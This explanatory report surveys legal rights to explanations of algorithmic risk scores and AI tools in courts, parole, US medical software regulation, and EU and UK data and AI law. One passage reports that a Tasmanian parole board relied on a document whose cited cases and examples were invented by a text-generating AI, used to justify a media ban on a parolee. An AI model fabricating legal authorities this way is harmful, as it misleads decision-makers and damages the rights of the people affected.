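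The Iowa case suggests that secrecy makes it harder for a defence lawyer to object in time. The lawyer has to object at the hearing, often within days of first seeing the score, and needs to know enough about the tool to say what is wrong with it. Together, *Loomis* and *Walls* support a defendant's right to see their own answers and results, but neither gives a defendant a right to the formula.

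### Laws that forbid secrecy

In 2019, Idaho passed a statute on pretrial risk assessment tools, section 19-1910 of its code, that requires more disclosure than the constitution does. Under the statute, the public may inspect, audit and test the documents and data that the builder used to create or validate a tool. A party to a case in which the court considered a score may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. No builder or user may invoke trade secrecy to keep the development and validation records out of a lawsuit.

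Under such a law, Loomis could have recalculated his score and hired an expert to examine the norm group. But Idaho's statute covers only decisions before trial, such as bail and conditions of release, and Loomis was challenging his sentence. The statute also does not require a tool to be accurate or fair; it lets people check whether it is, which helps only if someone has the time, skill and money to do so.

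The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), released for public comment in June 2026, would set a stricter rule. No court could use an opaque or unexplainable system in any process that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. The draft defines explainability as a system's capacity to explain the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output in terms that a judge or litigant without specialist technical knowledge can understand. An official who relied on an opaque system could not use its opacity to excuse a bad decision.

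The draft then bans risk scoring in court processes, explicitly including flight risk, recidivism and bail. The ban would apply even to a model that anyone could follow, so the drafters evidently did not think openness would solve the problem. The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems for courts as high-risk rather than banning them. It is less clear whether the draft's ban would cover the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns from data. Researchers used a large dataset to choose the PSA's points, but a clerk can add them up on paper.

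The draft also prohibits systems trained on "demonstrably biased datasets", though its list of definitions does not include bias. It covers only courts, tribunals and commissions that decide cases, so it probably would not apply to a score that prison staff use internally. The Supreme Court of India first set a deadline of 20 June for comments, and its *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) later responded to requests for more time. A final version would take effect in a particular court only when the relevant chief justice set a date.

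### The proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence

In American federal trials, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A party might try to avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output with no expert to vouch for it. Under the wording of proposed Rule 707 that Law360 quotes, a court could admit such output only if it met the same requirements, with an exception for basic scientific instruments.

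The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing all the federal rules decided in June 2026 not to recommend action and sent the draft back for revision and further study. The article also reports the Justice Department's earlier objections that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the advisory committee was planning a small conference on the draft for the autumn.

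Adopting Rule 707 would not have helped a defendant like Loomis, even in a federal court. The federal rules of evidence do not apply to sentencing, bail or the revocation of probation, the hearings where risk scores mostly appear. The rule would also require the output to be reliable but not explainable, so a black-box model with good validation might well pass. The rule could matter at trial, for instance if a prosecutor offered software's analysis of a DNA mixture.

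### How little American parole law requires

Parole boards have more freedom than sentencing judges. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a convicted person has no constitutional right to release before the sentence ends, and that the constitution does not protect the mere hope of parole.

A state can create a protected interest through the wording of its law. Nebraska's statute said that the board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of four listed reasons not to, and the Court accepted that this gave prisoners an expectation deserving some protection. That protection required only that the board give the prisoner a chance to be heard and tell him in what respects he fell short. The board did not have to specify the evidence behind its conclusion. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the Court confirmed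 that federal judges should ask only whether the prisoner got these procedures, not whether the evidence supported the result.

A board could probably satisfy *Greenholtz* by telling a prisoner "your risk of reoffending is too high", without revealing that the finding came from a score or how that score was calculated. Where state law leaves parole entirely to the board's discretion, the federal constitution may not require even that explanation. Prisoners who want more disclosure generally have to rely on state law, and legislatures can remove protections as well as add them. Louisiana removed protection when it let TIGER scores bar prisoners from a hearing.

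### Canada's question: has anyone tested the tool on people like him?

*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) illustrates the effect of a more demanding statute. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. Prison officials assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools, some of which estimated his risk of committing further violent or sexual crimes. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, and that poor results could affect his security level and prospects of parole.

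Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The service argued that this duty did not cover the results of risk assessment tests. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed and declared that the service had broken the law. The service had known for years of concerns that the tests might not work across cultures, and had kept using them without researching whether they did.

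The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims for lack of proof. That makes the ruling more useful to other prisoners, because it made the institution responsible for the research, and a prisoner can't run a validation study from his cell. Ewert's victory was limited, since he obtained a declaration but not a new parole decision.

Wisconsin had much the same gap in its evidence, because no study had validated COMPAS for the state's population. The court there required a warning saying so, while the Canadian court treated a lack of research as a breach of duty. Publishing the formula would not have met Ewert's objection, because he could have followed every step of the calculation and still not known whether the score was valid for a Métis man.

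### Written reasons with nothing behind them

A Tasmanian dispute over written reasons concerned a parole condition, not a risk score. Susan Neill-Fraser served 13 years for murdering her partner and left prison on parole in 2022, still maintaining her innocence. According to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says*, the parole board barred her in December 2024 from claiming in the media that she was innocent or wrongly convicted, then replaced the condition with a broader one in May 2025.

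The board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, Ben Hancock, which cited earlier cases in support of the restriction. Her lawyers told the Supreme Court of Tasmania that those cases did not exist. According to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the document's examples of similar conditions elsewhere were also plausible inventions by a text-generating AI program. The board withdrew the condition in August 2026 and did not defend it in court.

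On 15 September, Justice Stephen Estcourt formally set the condition aside because the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness, acted unreasonably in law and left the condition's meaning uncertain. The state's attorney-general demanded an explanation from the board. In October, the government commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the board's governance, including any other cases in which the board had received unreliable AI-generated material (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*).

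A rule that only required the board to write down its reasons would not have caught the invented cases here. The document that cited them "argued forcefully" for the condition, according to an account by Sue Neill-Fraser's lawyer in The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*. The fabrication came to light through her court challenge, well over a year after the board first restricted her speech. A lawyer could look up the cases because the document named them, but a prisoner whose board cites only a secret score has nothing comparable to check.

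## What must be disclosed about an AI tool used in American medical care?

Makers of some medical software can avoid federal review if they let clinicians check the basis of its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for decision support software, which suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments to health professionals. A separate rule has required makers of patient record software to disclose 31 facts about their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Neither the exemption nor the rule requires anyone to explain an output to the patient.

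### The exemption from device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Decision support software escapes regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
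2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the criteria in other ways. The health secretary can bring exempt software back under regulation by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

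Only software for professionals can be exempt from the device rules. An app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose is a device, even if its maker explains the calculation clearly. The software must also suggest rather than direct, so a tool that gives a single answer would normally be a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic or predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. For tools like these, avoiding regulation may depend entirely on whether a clinician can review the basis for the answer.

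### What a clinician should be able to review

To meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of the method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or AI;
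- a description of the data behind it, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients (by disease, sex, ethnicity or collection site, for example) and whether the developers tested the software on separate data;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything the software does not know, such as a missing laboratory result.

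Most of this information documents the system as a whole, and only the facts about the individual patient have to accompany each output. The recommendations also apply to proprietary software, so a maker can't cite trade secrecy to withhold this background from clinicians. This is more information than Eric Loomis got from the makers of COMPAS, although a plain-language description can still leave out the formula.

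The FDA's examples suggest that it wants specific information. In one, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclose its intended use and summary results. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the makers have not adequately disclosed which facts the software takes from the record and have not given details such as how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity. A doctor who treats many women with dense breasts can't tell from the number 100,000 whether the cases include enough patients like hers.

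The doctor in this example also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A points table would show them. For a neural network, the maker would probably have to supply a post hoc explanation, and the guidance includes no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model. A maker might therefore satisfy the agency with a list of influential variables that misrepresents what the model computed.

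### Two ranked lists of treatments

Suppose a psychiatrist is treating a 78-year-old woman for depression, and software ranks one drug first after analysing a database of clinical studies. If most of the relevant studies enrolled only people under 65, the ranking may be a poor guide to her treatment. The psychiatrist can't discover this without knowing which studies the software used.

The FDA gives two examples that differ on this point. In both, software uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to rank authorised treatments by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. Neither is for urgent use, and users of both have the time and training to assess the studies.

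| What the doctor can see | Cancer drug list | Depression treatment list |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Facts taken from the patient's record | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| Studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Yes | No |
| **Legal status** | **Not a device** | **Device** |

The makers of the cancer tool also say how they selected the studies and summarise the strength of each, such as how many patients it had and whether it was randomised.

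The two tools could use the same method and be equally accurate. The makers of the depression tool could avoid the device rules by adding the missing information, without changing how the software ranks treatments. Otherwise, they can still sell it but must follow those rules, which may require FDA clearance or approval first.

This arrangement is sensible if clinicians use the information they receive. But reading several full study reports takes longer than most appointments allow, and the criterion concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, whether or not they do it. The FDA tells makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader, and says some may need to test whether their design works for users. Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

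The bargain also depends on device regulation giving patients comparable protection. But when Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021, most AI devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, so a doctor using one may have neither a good explanation nor trial evidence. For exempt software, no federal reviewer checks the maker's disclosures before sale.

### Why urgent decisions fall outside the exemption

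The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent review criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It also cites the risk that clinicians will rely too much on the software, which it considers greater when they are in a hurry. The FDA counts failing to act because the software gave no warning as overreliance.

The time frame of a prediction can therefore change the software's legal status. Software that estimates cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A tool that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant, to help plan the operation, can also avoid enforcement. A tool that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action remains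 a device.

An alarm for sepsis or stroke is likewise a device, even if its maker attaches an explanation. This holds even for simple tools, such as one of the FDA's examples, which applies a scoring rule to a radiologist's findings to determine whether a suspected stroke patient should receive a particular drug. A doctor might be able to follow such a rule quickly, so time pressure alone is not always a convincing reason to say that nobody could review it. But the maker would be relying on every user to review it in an emergency, when a missed error could be fatal.

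### Why image analysis falls outside it too

The statute itself excludes image analysis from the exemption, however well the software explains its results. The network used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays is therefore a device even if its heat map shows exactly which parts of the image it relied on. Software that works from the radiologist's written report might qualify for the exemption, because the report counts as medical information.

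The same distinction applies to measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. It would treat five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but it allows exempt software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood panel. It also counts genetic sequences as patterns.

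The agency notes that it has regulated products of this kind for many years, but this history doesn't address explanation. A better argument is Cinà and colleagues' point that doctors find explanations harder to interpret for images than for patient records, which would make independent review difficult even with plenty of time.

### The rise and removal of the model card

A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), issued the disclosure rule for record software. ONC certifies patient record software that meets its standards. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, so a condition of certification affects most American medical care.

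ONC published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", a list that people came to call a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the card covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, and its known risks. It also covered the training data, validation and performance results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers separately had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

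A hospital considering a purchase could learn from a model card that the developers had trained the tool only on adults, or had never tested it outside the hospital where they built it. But a nurse could not use the card to find out why an alert had gone off for a particular patient.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish both the cards and the risk management duty in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removed only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described it as significantly scaled back. ONC still abolished the cards.

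The rule's main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Three of the rule's instructions take effect on January 1, 2027, but *Nonalgorithmic* gives the December date for the end of the model cards.

### Were the cards worth keeping?

A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but, as Nonalgorithmic reports, gave three reasons for its decision: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

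The finding about clinicians is a weak reason to remove the cards. Some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and monitor its safety. These staff need the information before a clinician sees an alert, and how often clinicians open a card is poor evidence of whether a purchasing committee read it.

The cost argument is harder to assess because the health department's estimated savings of $1.55 billion cover the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that developers will have more time for providers' specific needs and that lower barriers to entry will give providers more choice. This may be right, though a hospital choosing among more products also needs some way to compare them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed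 several of the changes to certification without singling out the cards.

Many decision support tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for them, but this slightly overstates the gap. A maker that relies on the decision support exemption must still let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations, or it is selling an unauthorised device. However, no agency routinely checks that makers meet this requirement, and they do not have to disclose who paid for the tool or how they will monitor its performance. Makers that also sell medical devices in Europe will have documentation duties there in any case.

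Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the maker updates the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this. A small clinic has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret the answers, so it loses more from the end of a common standard.

Even a complete card would not have shown how a tool performs after a hospital starts using it. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, which decides in advance whether the program will pay for certain treatments, shows what records of use can add. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Of every 100 requests, the software left 38 unapproved, and people then approved about 22 of those. These were not necessarily errors, since the software may have been passing doubtful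 cases to a person. Officials could count them only because someone had recorded both the software's result and the final decision, and the public learned of them only through a lawsuit over public records. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep similar records of alerts that staff override.

### The duty not to discriminate

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC mentioned comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the health department explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes paper flowcharts as well as AI.

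Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use variables that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using each of those tools leads to discrimination. Using such a variable is not automatically unlawful. These duties took effect on May 1, 2025. ONC evidently still regarded the rule as in force in October 2026, since it cited the rule as a reason for dropping the cards.

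Section 1557 puts the duty on the hospital, but the maker has the information. A hospital can't tell from a risk score whether race was one of the inputs. The model card had to list the use of characteristics such as race and sex as inputs, so removing the card makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow. A hospital can ask the maker, but the rule doesn't require the maker to answer.

Checking a tool's input variables can also fail to reveal bias. A model that uses the cost of past care as a proxy label for illness may contain no variable for race and still underestimate the needs of a group that has had less access to care. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have to compare the tool's results across groups to notice the problem.

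### Colorado's attempt to inform the patient

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, went further than the federal rules by giving rights to the people affected. Its terms have been in dispute ever since. Legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block enforcement, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. Anyone relying on the act should check which version applies.

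As signed, it covered AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", including those about health care and insurance. Developers had to document the purpose, training data, limitations and foreseeable risks of their systems. Organisations using the systems had to assess their impact regularly and tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision. If the decision went against someone, the organisation had to give reasons, state how far AI had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. The person could correct mistaken data and appeal.

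A patient whose insurer refused to pay for an operation could have learned from such a notice, for example, that the software had relied on an outdated diagnosis. The act did not require companies to reveal trade secrets, so the notice might have given the reasons for the refusal but not the software's formula.

It also left out systems that supplement human decisions without replacing them. Much of the software clinicians use would probably fall into that category, including the exempt tools whose makers expect a doctor to review the recommendation. The patient's right to reasons would then matter more when an insurer or hospital let the software largely decide than when a doctor had weighed its advice.

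## What explanation can a person demand under European and British law?

People in the EU have a right to an explanation when software alone makes a significant decision about them. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, though lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation contained such a right. It seldom helps patients, because a doctor usually makes the decision, and it doesn't cover police, prisons or criminal courts, which have separate data rules. The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. That right covers reoffending scores but not most diagnostic software. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then relaxed its version in February 2026.

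### The argument over four articles of the GDPR

When an organisation collects data from a person or obtains it elsewhere, Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell that person about automated decision-making. It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later, including after a decision.

Article 22 bars an organisation from making a decision with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest.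 A private clinic's contract with its patients would therefore not be enough to let it use software alone to turn them away because of their medical records.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* nevertheless predicted in 2016 that the law would effectively create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that legislators had left it out of the binding text. On their reading, people could get only a general description of the system, which an organisation could write before it had made a decision about anyone. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their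 other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German company that scores creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

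The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2023) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded information from the company that had it, only from the bank, which did not. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so organisations must obey it even if nobody complains.

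Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a finding of fact made SCHUFA's score a decision. The same score could therefore fall under Article 22 in one organisation and outside it in another. If a health insurer refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose score falls below a threshold, the score very probably counts as a decision, even if an employee signs each refusal. That would be much harder to argue for the software in Medicare's Texas pilot, because clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not approved.

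### What a meaningful explanation contains

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

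In 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The company added nothing to it, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what she should receive. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth.

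In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU largely settled the academic dispute by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it.

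The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed her result. This is easy to work out with a points table like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because anyone can change one answer and add up the points again.

The words "actually applied" could be hard to satisfy with a neural network, because an organisation that relies on an unfaithful post hoc explanation may not be describing the procedure it applied. The judgment did not have to address this, and it set no test of how closely the explanation must match the procedure. But it gives people a good argument against an explanation that is merely plausible.

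Trade secrecy is no longer an automatic ground for refusing a request. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted CK to have. The authority or court could check the formula even though CK might never see it.

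The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but requires less by way of justification. Recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures against discrimination, but a person who learns that her postcode lowered her score has no clear right to be told why postcodes should matter. German law comes closer to requiring a justification. The data behind a credit score must be demonstrably relevant to the behaviour it predicts, under a recognised statistical method, and the score cannot be based on addresses alone. The German court in OQ's case seriously doubted whether that law was compatible with the GDPR.

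### Separate rules for police, prisons and criminal courts

Neither judgment would have directly helped Eric Loomis obtain the COMPAS formula, even in Europe, because the GDPR does not apply when the authorities use personal data to investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. Those uses fall under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each EU country implements through its own legislation.

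Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or health. An EU country that copied Louisiana's TIGER rule would have to let a prisoner have a person intervene in his case.

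People can ask the authorities what data they hold, why they hold it and who has received it. But the directive's list omits the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved", and, as in the GDPR, only a recital mentions an explanation. Countries may restrict access to protect an investigation and may let their rules of criminal procedure govern access to court files. A defendant who wants to know how a score works may therefore do better to rely on the right to a fair trial.

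In a 2022 judgment on screening airline passengers for terrorism and serious crime, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

### What the AI Act requires makers to tell users

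The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if Annex III lists its use, such as assessing the risk of reoffending. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this second group because EU law regulates it as a medical device.

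**Article 10** requires developers to train and test a system on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, and look for biases that could harm health, infringe fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. These requirements address Jeffrey Ewert's complaint about the tools that Canadian prison officials used to assess him.

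**Article 13** requires systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The maker's instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a maker can probably comply without explaining each result. The instructions go to the hospital or prison using the system, not to the patient or prisoner.

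Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. Good design makes it possible for a radiologist to judge independently, but can't ensure that a radiologist with 80 scans to read will do so.

None of these three duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, but standards and national authorities were not ready. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act so that the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Commission can also reduce the duties for products such as medical devices where existing product law gives equivalent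 protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

### Who can use Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online version of the amended text. The right applies only if the organisation based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are excluded.

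The words "listed in Annex III" exclude most diagnostic devices. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has entries for reoffending risk, emergency triage and eligibility for public health services, but none for diagnosis. The Commission's examples, including those in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* guide, help to show which systems the annex covers.

| System | Entry in Annex III | Covered by Article 86? |
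|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score for parole decisions | 6(d) | Yes |
| Reoffending score in a criminal court | 6(d) | Yes |
| Software that ranks emergency patients | 5(d) | Yes |
| Public authority's check on who is eligible for a mammogram | 5(a) | Yes |
| Software that reads the mammogram | None | No |

A parole applicant has a better claim under Article 86 than under the GDPR's model, because Article 86 applies even if officials considered other evidence. If a parole authority turned him down partly because of a high score, it would have to tell him that it used the score, how much the score mattered and what else counted against him. It might not have to tell him which facts raised the score, since the article requires an explanation of the system's role, not its logic. A court could decide that an explanation without those facts is not meaningful, but the text does not settle the point.

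The person must also ask the right institution. Article 86 applies to a decision taken by the "deployer", which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as the body using the system under its authority. If a probation service runs the software and a judge reads the score in a report, the probation service could say that it made no decision, and the judge could say that the court did not use the system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, and judges could close this one in the same way.

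The EU's AI Act may not cover a simple points table at all, because the act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. India's draft ban might not cover such a table either.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned software that predicts offending or reoffending solely from profiling or personality traits. The AI Act Service Desk considers scores for convicted or detained people lawful in principle, because verifiable facts already link those people to a crime.

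Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour on a patient's chest X-ray, and the radiologist agrees with the software. Article 86 does not apply, because the software is not listed in Annex III. The GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't either, because the radiologist made the decision. The patient can still use the GDPR to request the personal data the hospital holds about her, which should include the software's result for her scan if the hospital kept it. To find out why the software missed the tumour, she would probably have to bring a negligence claim or rely on national law on patients' rights.

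It is strange that a patient can demand an explanation if software puts her low in an emergency queue, but not if it overlooks her cancer. Device law already requires evidence of safety before sale, which is a reason to give her the software's test results but does not justify giving her nothing.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. They include many people in the criminal justice system, because the Law Enforcement Directive contains no equivalent right.

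It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the original timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so an authority could argue that no system will qualify until December 2027. It also postponed the duty to tell people that such a system was used on them, so many would not know to ask for an explanation.

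The act will not apply to systems already in use when the high-risk rules start unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A prison service that already uses a reoffending score may therefore have more than three years to comply.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A hospital can't tell whether its software misses more tumours in one ethnic group than another unless it knows or can estimate its patients' ethnicity. But the GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original AI Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems.

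The European Union still allows organisations to use this data to correct bias only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for such limits in January 2026.

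Hospitals and prisons may now run these checks, but Article 4a does not require them to. It also forbids them to share the sensitive data with other parties. A prisoner's expert could not use the article to obtain the data and repeat the test, and would have to rely on the prison's account of the results.

### Britain's looser rules

The European Commission has also proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR. Its November 2025 draft would replace the prohibition with a list of permitted automated decisions. It would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. The July 2026 regulation did not include this change, but the separate proposal may since have become law, so it is worth checking before relying on Article 22.

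Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the reforms the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they give those people information about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

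The old restrictions still largely apply to health data. Software may not make a significant decision on its own if the decision is based even partly on such data, unless either the person explicitly consents or the decision is required by a contract or law and there is a substantial public interest. The change therefore affects hospitals less than landlords or lenders.

These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The act does not define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's GDPR still lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

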